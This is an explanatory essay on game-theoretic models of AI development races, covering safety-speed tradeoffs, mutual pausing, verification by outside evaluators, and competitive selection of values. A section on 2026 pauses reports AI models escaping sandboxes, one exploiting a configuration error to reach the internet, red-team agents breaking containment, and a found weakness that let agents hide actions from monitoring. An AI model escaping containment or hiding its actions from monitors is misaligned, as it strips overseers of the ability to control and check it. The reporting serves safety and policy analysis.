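| Fast | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

With p = 0.2, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so both go fast and average 40 each, when they could have had 50 each with no risk of disaster. With p = 0.6, a developer whose rival is safe does better by being safe too, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes at p = 0.5, where the expected payoff from going fast alone, 100(1 − p), equals the 50 from sharing.

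In the stag hunt, being safe is better only if the rival's chance of being safe is above (1 − p)/p, which is 67% at p = 0.6 and 25% at p = 0.8. A developer that expects its rival to go fast will therefore go fast too, even if it thinks disaster is more likely than not. The rival has already created the danger, so staying safe would only give up the prize. Holding back becomes at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does, only when disaster is certain, according to the original poster in the discussion under the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

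That reasoning is weaker if a second fast developer adds its own danger. If each brings a separate 60% risk, two fast developers get an average payoff of only 8 each, and a developer needs to be only 44% confident, rather than 67%, that its rival will go slow for slowing down to be the better choice.

The developers may also disagree about the risk, in which case the more optimistic one determines how fast both go. A developer that believes p is 0.2 will go fast whatever its rival does. If the rival believes p is 0.6 but knows what the first developer thinks, it will go fast as well.

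### From patents to AI

Economists first studied this kind of problem in races for patents. Suppose an invention is worth 100, and a research project that costs 30 has a 50% chance of producing it. A firm working alone expects to gain 20. If a second firm starts a similar project, and the two share the reward when both succeed, each expects to gain 7.5. The second firm therefore has a reason to enter, although the firms' combined expected gain falls from 20 to 15. Its project costs 30 and adds only 25 to the expected value of the invention, but the second firm also takes 12.5 of the first firm's expected reward.

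Glenn Loury found in 1979 that when the first firm to succeed takes the whole reward, each firm in his model invests more than would be best for all of them together. In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race with several stages and found that firms try hardest when they are close together, and that the leader tries harder than the follower.

Speed in these models costs only money, as effort does in a lobbying contest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made it cost safety. Their race to build the first powerful AI works like this:

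1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the AI.
4. The AI works safely with probability s, using the winner's s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

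The number e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so it lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses 20% safety if e = 1 and 40% if e = 0.5. The most capable team wins in both cases, and it gives up safety only to keep the second team from overtaking it.

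When teams know only their own capability, each chooses c/(1 + (n − 1)e). When they know nobody's, not even their own, each chooses μ/(ne). Both formulas have a maximum of 1. For μ = 1, the average risk of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
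| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk throughout the table. Armstrong and colleagues found that both are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. A larger μ makes skill matter more. With two teams and e = 1, doubling μ to 2 lowers the three risks to 0%, 33% and 42%. But if enmity is very low and teams know only their own capability, a third team can reduce the risk slightly, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

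Every team would be better off if all were fully safe, at least before they learn who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's average payoff in this model, with n teams, as average safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For two teams with e = 1, the average payoff is 0.5 if both are fully safe and 0.17 if they race knowing each other's capability.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. In the table, teams are always safest when they know nothing. But once teams know about themselves, also knowing about their rivals makes no difference to the risk when e = 1 and reduces it when e = 0.5, because a team that can see it has a comfortable lead doesn't need to cut corners in case a rival is close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that rivals compete less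 when they discover that they are far apart and more when they discover that they are close. It also reports that for most parameter values, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead counts for more as when it counts for less.

### The shared danger and the prize

A lab that speeds up exposes its rivals to more danger and reduces their chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much each effect adds to the speed of a race.

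His model covers the period in which AI systems go from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Slowing down gives safety research more time before models become dangerous, but a lab that arrives later than its rivals is less likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

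Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, the month must remove 0.25% to make up for the later payoff. A lab acting alone bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75%. It requires another 7.5% because delay lowers its odds of winning the prize. In total, it refuses a month's delay that removes less than about 8.3%.

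Gan then removed the two forces one at a time. "Counting the whole danger" here means that a lab gives full weight to the danger from its own research:

| Three labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Competing for the prize but counting the whole danger | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Counting a third of the danger but with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
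| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest for the prize first removes 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. If the labs first count the whole danger, the probability falls to 33%, and ending the contest then removes only the last 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the contest and the labs' undercounting of the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

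The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. When Gan assumed a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the shares fell to 69% and 20%, for an average of 44%. At the lower risk, the shared danger accounts for slightly more of the race than the prize does.

These inputs are scenario judgements, so the results are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed to make the model produce that figure. The model therefore shows how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for labs to race this fast, not whether they do. No reward for speed, however strong, produces the assumed pace if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12% or the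 period is shorter than about 13 months.

With the other settings unchanged, two labs would take 28 months and face a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four would take less than 15 months and face an 81% probability. In this comparison, the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the higher probability comes entirely from stronger incentives to race.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's slow pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same pace would achieve if all three kept to it. If the prize is small enough compared with the rest of what is at stake, a little restraint by one lab instead makes the others speed up.

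Requiring more safety research helps, but racing labs undo part of the benefit by moving faster. When every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed.

Gan finds that open publication would slow the labs to the common rule's pace if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all three labs forward together, so a lab would weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result about information, because the teams in their model learn how good their rivals are without improving themselves. In practice, a lab that delays publication keeps its head start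 until it publishes, and one that keeps some research secret still has a reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### People in a race

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a simpler model of a race, in which each developer repeatedly chooses between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but each unsafe choice raises the developer's own risk of losing the reward to a setback.

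Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the final prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers then do better per round than two unsafe ones if the risk from always being unsafe exceeds 33%. But in a population that starts with equal numbers of each, unsafe development spreads unless that risk exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developed safely.

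In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of this game online. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. Two Safe players got 1 each and two Unsafe players got 2 each, but if only one player chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and games averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied got 50 each.

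Only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
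|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group later, and participants from South Africa made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Risk alone may not explain the difference.

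The rules may help explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and has 110 before any setback. Even with a 90% maximum, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds brings only a 10% risk of a setback, so that player averages 99. Each player can gain by being slightly less safe than the other, much as sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other.

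Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns that might explain people's choices. The clearest was that people followed their rivals. The odds that someone chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just chosen it.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the effect of earlier choices, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. The idea that people take more risks when they fall behind is therefore a plausible hypothesis for a new experiment to test. In Harris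 and Vickers' model of a patent race, by comparison, the leader tries harder.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models, recorded 60 sequences of choices for each, and compared these with the choices of 340 of the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to people.

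Behaviour differed even where averages were similar. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences by their pattern of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. All of Opus 5's sequences fell into two of these, both starting with a round in which both players were safe. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fit none of the eleven.

The models also differed in how they reacted to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt gave it a risk-tolerant personality, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

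It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for each option raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the results may reflect how a model responds to a particular prompt more than how it would behave in a real race.

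### When competition pays for safety

Competition can instead favor caution if careless developers bear the harm they cause and careful ones benefit. Suppose a disaster in the two-developer example ruins only the developer responsible, and a rival that survives takes the prize. With p = 0.6, going fast against a safe rival still earns 40, while being safe earns 50. Against a fast rival, being safe now earns 60, because the rival fails 60% of the time, while going fast earns 32. Being safe is therefore best whatever the rival does. With p = 0.2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, careless players also bore their own risk, but a safe player who had fallen behind didn't get the prize when the winner suffered a setback.

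*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where safer firms take business from their rivals. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

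In this model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and let it take sales from the others. The second firm in the patent race also entered to take business from its rival, but here competing for business makes the product safer.

The size of the effect depends on the market. Suppose the cost of accidents falls in inverse proportion to the amount of safety training, and the provider does little training itself. Five firms with fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) would each do about 1.9 times as much training as would maximise their joint profit. But each would do about 20% less than if there were only two firms, because each firm has fewer sales to protect when it has more rivals.

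The provider may spend too little on safety training even if the only goal is industry profit, because the training benefits all the firms and the provider recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains with each of them over fees. Tsoy limits the model to smaller accidents, such as unqualified advice or offensive replies, whose costs fall on the firm using the chatbot. The model leaves out catastrophes, which would harm everyone, including the careless developer.

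## When can racing rivals stop together?

In the two-developer example, each side chose its speed once and could not respond to the other. Real developers can watch each other and stop later. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why stopping together is so hard.

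### Where firms stop when each can see the other

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until each stops permanently. A firm's profit grows with its own technology and shrinks with its rival's. As long as either firm is advancing, there is some risk per year, called the hazard, of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology level.

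Suppose one firm has already stopped. If the other advances a little further, it raises all its later profits by some proportion, but it also risks losing them all. It should therefore continue only while the proportional gain is larger than the hazard. If π(x, y) is its profit at level x with a rival at level y, and λ(x) is the hazard, it stops once

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(x,y)}{\partial x} \le \lambda(x).$$

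In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress makes the technology itself more valuable at a rate of 30% a year. A firm that pulls ahead of an equal rival also gains market share at an initial rate of 50% a year, for a total gain of 80%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and reaches 80% after about three and a half years. (These are continuous rates, so a hazard of 50% a year means a 39% chance of disaster within a year.)

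Neither firm goes past that point if each can see immediately when the other stops. Suppose both are still advancing when they reach it. If one stops, the other sees this and does best to stop too, so the first firm can end the danger without falling behind. If the first firm continues instead, it does worse even in the best case, where its rival stays where it is.

This point is a ceiling and not necessarily where the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that the leading firm always gets at least as far as a firm whose rival had never left the starting line. The example gives:

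| | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best date for both firms if they could bind themselves to it | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Earliest the leader stops | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Latest the leader stops | 3.5 years | 78% |

Firms that can see each other can therefore stop together, but much later than they would like. Most of the 80% gain comes from pulling ahead, which neither firm does while both are advancing. If the firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would count only the 30% that both gain when choosing it.

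### When a stop goes unnoticed

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing.

Suppose a firm's progress raises its own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. The hazard is a constant 50% a year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The hazard is already larger than the gain, so two firms that could see each other perfectly would stop at once. Each would then have profits worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both raced until disaster, their profits would be worth only 1.8 times that amount. The table gives the value of two other choices against a rival that stops as soon as it sees the other stop:

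| Average delay | Stopping first | Racing on beside a rival that has stopped, until noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 years | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 1 year | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 1 month | 9.4 | 9.8 |

With an average delay of 20 years, stopping first is worth less than the 1.8 from racing. If each firm expects the other to race, both will therefore race until disaster, although they could also stop together. Racing becomes worth more than stopping first once the delay exceeds 15 years. That threshold would still be over eight years if the hazard were only just above 30%, but it would be three years if firms discounted the future at 50% a year. Slow news alone is therefore unlikely to keep patient firms in such a dangerous race.

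With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so both may hold out for a while. The expected time lost shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

### When a rival might never stop

Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. In the last version of the model, each firm is either rational or a type that races forever whatever happens. Suppose each thinks there is only a 16% chance that the other is rational. With the same numbers as before, a firm's choices are worth:

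| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Wait until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first without an agreed date | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.59 | 2.55 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| 2 years | 2.59 | 2.73 | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| 1 year | 2.59 | 2.88 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The first two columns assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, while the last two assume that it races until it sees a stop.

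Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped first breaks an agreement that would have held, and makes restraint possible again only when detection is faster still. With a four-year delay, rational firms will stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped takes too long. With a two-year delay, waiting becomes the better choice. But if both wait, neither stops, and the delay is still too long for either to gain by stopping first, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a one-year delay, stopping first is worth more than racing, so endless racing is no longer certain.

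How much trust the firms need depends on the delay. With a four-year delay, every equilibrium is an endless race if each firm gives the other less than a 15% chance of being rational. Between 15% and 32%, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 32%, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, so endless racing becomes less likely. At 50%, two firms that are both rational race forever with a probability of at most 22%. A one-year delay lowers this limit to 2.4%.

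These required levels of trust are low, mainly because the hazard of ruin is so high. With a one-year delay, stopping is worthwhile for a firm once it sees about a 13% chance that its rival will stop too. If the firms agreed that the hazard was only 35%, the threshold would be about 21%.

### Slowing down until safety catches up

It is a strong assumption that stopping is permanent, and also that a technology becomes harmless once nobody is improving it. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm cannot remove the danger by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then respond to how fast the hazard is growing rather than to its level, so a severe but steady hazard does not end the race.

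*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a steady pace. Danger arises whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, even if that firm has paused. Firms that start level with safety can avoid disaster altogether by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as safety does.

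Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and profits respond to progress as before. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 2.5 percentage points a year, which is half the difference between 30% and 25%. A firm that slows down alone gives up 15 points, half of 30%. If the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety, these two numbers separate three regions:

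| Hazard while ahead of safety | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing |
| From 2.5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, while both always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

With a hazard of 10%, pacing is worth 13.3 times current annual profit and racing 6.7 times. Both firms would much prefer to pace, but they can still keep racing. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows can avoid the 10% hazard by pacing until the rival catches up, but it would lose 15% in growth. These results assume strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand. Some strategies that also respond to past behaviour can do better.

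Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If it advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, the dividing lines would fall to 1% and 6%, because firms would gain less by racing. However, the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may accept a hazard of 2% a year even if it is far too high for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms see each other's models only at release. A firm can then build a lead in secret, and its rival responds only after a delay. In the running example, pacing survives a delay of up to about six months if the hazard is 3%, and up to about two and a half years if it is 5%. If the hazard is above 15%, pacing survives any delay. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could shorten the delay.

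### What the firms know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could become less safe when they learned how capable their rivals were. *Racing to Ruin* points out that this race is static, because each team chooses its level of safety once and so cannot reward a rival for holding back. Teams can use information about capabilities only to judge how close the contest is.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know at the start how advanced their rivals are. To respond to a rival, they need to learn whether it has since stopped or sped up. Because firms can respond to each other, one firm's restraint can achieve more here than in Gan's model, where the other labs keep racing when one slows down.

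Publishing a lab's test scores mainly shows rivals how capable its models are. An inspector might confirm that the lab has kept to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable those models are. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since a rival that knows a lab's past capabilities and its pace can estimate its current capabilities.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

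Governments have faced the same problem with weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited declared sites at short notice, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. Banning the whole class also made violations easier to prove, because finding a single missile was enough.

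Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun flight-testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty itself.

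This fits the prediction that restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes years to detect, but doesn't prove it. The inspectors' permanent post had been at a different factory, so they might have missed the new missile anyway. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The United States had in effect stopped first, by renouncing biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, later said he had believed that the Americans were hiding one too. The two countries had little trust and no way to check on each other, so American restraint did not lead the Soviets to stop.

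AI data centres are hard to hide, but it is difficult to tell from outside whether one is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the developers' records.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its own training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

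During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents found ways to escape them and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

This resembles the second model, in which a firm pauses to let safety catch up with its capabilities. But a company with no rivals might also stop to repair its security. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own security failures, so they are weak evidence about whether a lab will stop because a rival has.

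The September pause, which lasted only 11 days, shows how late news of a restart can arrive. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A rival relying on public statements could have kept holding back for three weeks after OpenAI restarted.

Outsiders had not confirmed that the repairs worked either. The evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Among other weaknesses, they found one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified this.

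### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could keep up. Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon expressed support. These statements don't show which region of the model the companies are in. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer can honestly say it would prefer everyone to slow down, and then race no matter what its rivals do.

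Amodei proposed that each company first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access, which he called the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

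Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. The redactions matter for pacing because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Rivals would need some of that information, or METR's summary of it, to judge how fast Anthropic was moving.

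Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to do this job. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it grants METR.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an evaluator only needs to tell rivals what is happening and doesn't need the power to stop anyone. If one rival withdrew the evaluator's access, that would itself warn the others, provided they heard about it. But rivals must believe the evaluator's reports, so doubts about METR's independence are as serious for pacing as they are for ordinary oversight.

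### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on how models behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

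In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back without a court or regulator because their rivals would respond if they didn't. The lack of legal penalties therefore doesn't by itself mean the Accord must fail. The larger problem for pacing is that none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a company could race at full speed and still pass every audit. The models give no reason to expect the Accord to slow development unless the companies also agree on a pace and let auditors report on it.

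Any such agreement would also have to deal with developers outside it. The Accord's controls don't appear to cover the wider industry, and a developer that has promised nothing has the same effect as the firm in the model that never stops. Rivals who agree to hold back may also be protecting their profits more than the public. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned against letting them use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

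The signers met administration officials again on 3 December and set deadlines. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have board committees review their compliance by then.

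None of these dates had arrived when the companies met, so they had no record of compliance yet. Even full compliance would show only that the companies can keep promises about monitoring their own models. To test pacing, a lab would have to slow down in a way its rivals could verify, while those rivals could still race ahead. If the industry is in the middle region described in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rivals might slow down too, or they might all continue because each expects the others to keep racing. Continued racing alone would therefore not show that the danger was too low, or trust too weak, for them to stop together.

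## Does unlimited competition remove everything that does not help to win?

Rivals in a race may give up safety although none of them wants to. In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition can do the same to anything people value. (Moloch is the god to whom parents in the Hebrew Bible sacrifice their children.) The argument goes like this:

1. Agents compete for something they need, such as customers or territory, and they don't all compete in the same way.
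2. Some find that they can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, such as leisure or clean water.
3. Those who make the sacrifice grow, or others copy them.
4. The rest must make it too or disappear. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead any more.
5. The same happens to the next value, until only what helps to win is left.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste. He then earns $999 while the others earn $699.

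Economists had already used much of this reasoning to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets can favour firms that act sensibly, even if nobody in those firms is sensible. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations, the travellers still driving the next day will all be on that road. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which don't act as if they maximised profit tend to lose their resources. This idea became known as the market selection hypothesis.

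*The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes where such selection might end. In one scenario, people copy their minds onto computers and gradually hand over their thinking to more efficient specialised programs, until nobody conscious is left. In another, beings who enjoy music, humour and friendship lose out to beings who only work.

### Selection at the edge of space

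*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models an extreme case, in which colonists settle at a star, build up resources, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who move outwards at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the first colonists wanted.

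At the very edge of the colonized region, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives, on average, to found a new colony. If more survived, some colonists could pull ahead of the rest by launching earlier or flying further. Suppose one seed in a trillion survives the journey, so a colony has to launch a trillion. If the colony could halve the danger per light year, the chance of survival would rise to one in a million (the square root of one in a trillion). It would then need to launch only a million of these tougher seeds, but it would still lose nearly all of them.

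Colonists who spend resources on anything besides expansion can lose the frontier to rivals who don't, even if this delays them only slightly. Suppose each step outwards covers 50 light years and takes 500 years, and a colony's resources double every ten years. Colonists who spend half their resources on music need ten more years at each step to launch the same number of seeds. After 50 steps they are 500 years behind, which is a whole step, and their rivals have already taken the stars they were heading for.

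Hanson's result depends on colonisation taking many steps. With two steps instead of 50, the musical colonists would be only 20 years behind. *Space races* points out that a civilisation that settles very distant places directly goes through few generations, so competition may lead it to a different strategy. Hanson's result also requires colonies that differ, decide for themselves and cannot protect empty stars by agreement. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

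### When selection is weak

Competition on Earth is often weaker than in Hanson's model. For it to be as strong, successful agents would have to pass on whatever made them successful. If a bakery thrives because its street became fashionable, other bakeries gain nothing by copying its working hours.

Selection also takes time. If a practice slows a firm's growth by five percentage points a year, firms with that practice fall from half the market to 1% in about 92 years. If it slows growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the same fall takes about 4,600 years, and the market will probably be unrecognizable by then.

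An agent with spare resources can also spend them on its values. A bakery that gives away bread worth 2% of its sales survives if its profit margin is 5% and closes if the margin is 1%. A patent, loyal customers or a rich owner can therefore protect an unprofitable value. Alchian's travellers likewise needed only a route with petrol, not the best possible one. Schaffer showed that the firms that survive may not be the ones that maximise profit.

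Law can change which behaviour wins. A farmer on the lake gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a reliable fine of $300 is enough to stop him. Alexander accepted that spare resources, physical limits, consumers' wishes and coordination all limit the process, but he feared that technology would weaken several of these protections. Bostrom thought that only a singleton, a single authority at the highest level, could reliably control evolution in the long run. That would remove the danger of competition, but nobody could compete with the authority if it turned out to be bad.

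Step 5 is also weak because many values help their holders win. A reputation for honesty attracts customers who can recognise it, and groups whose members help each other can outgrow groups whose members don't.

### Do markets select the people who are right?

Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied when markets favour people with accurate beliefs. In their 2006 model, people can bet on or insure against every possible event (economists call such markets complete), total resources stay within limits, and everyone saves and invests as well as their beliefs allow. In the simplest case, each person's survival then depends on

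$$\ln\beta-\sum_s p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{q_s},$$

where β is the person's discount factor, p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the person assigns to it. The sum is 0 for someone whose beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Whoever has the highest total eventually owns almost everything.

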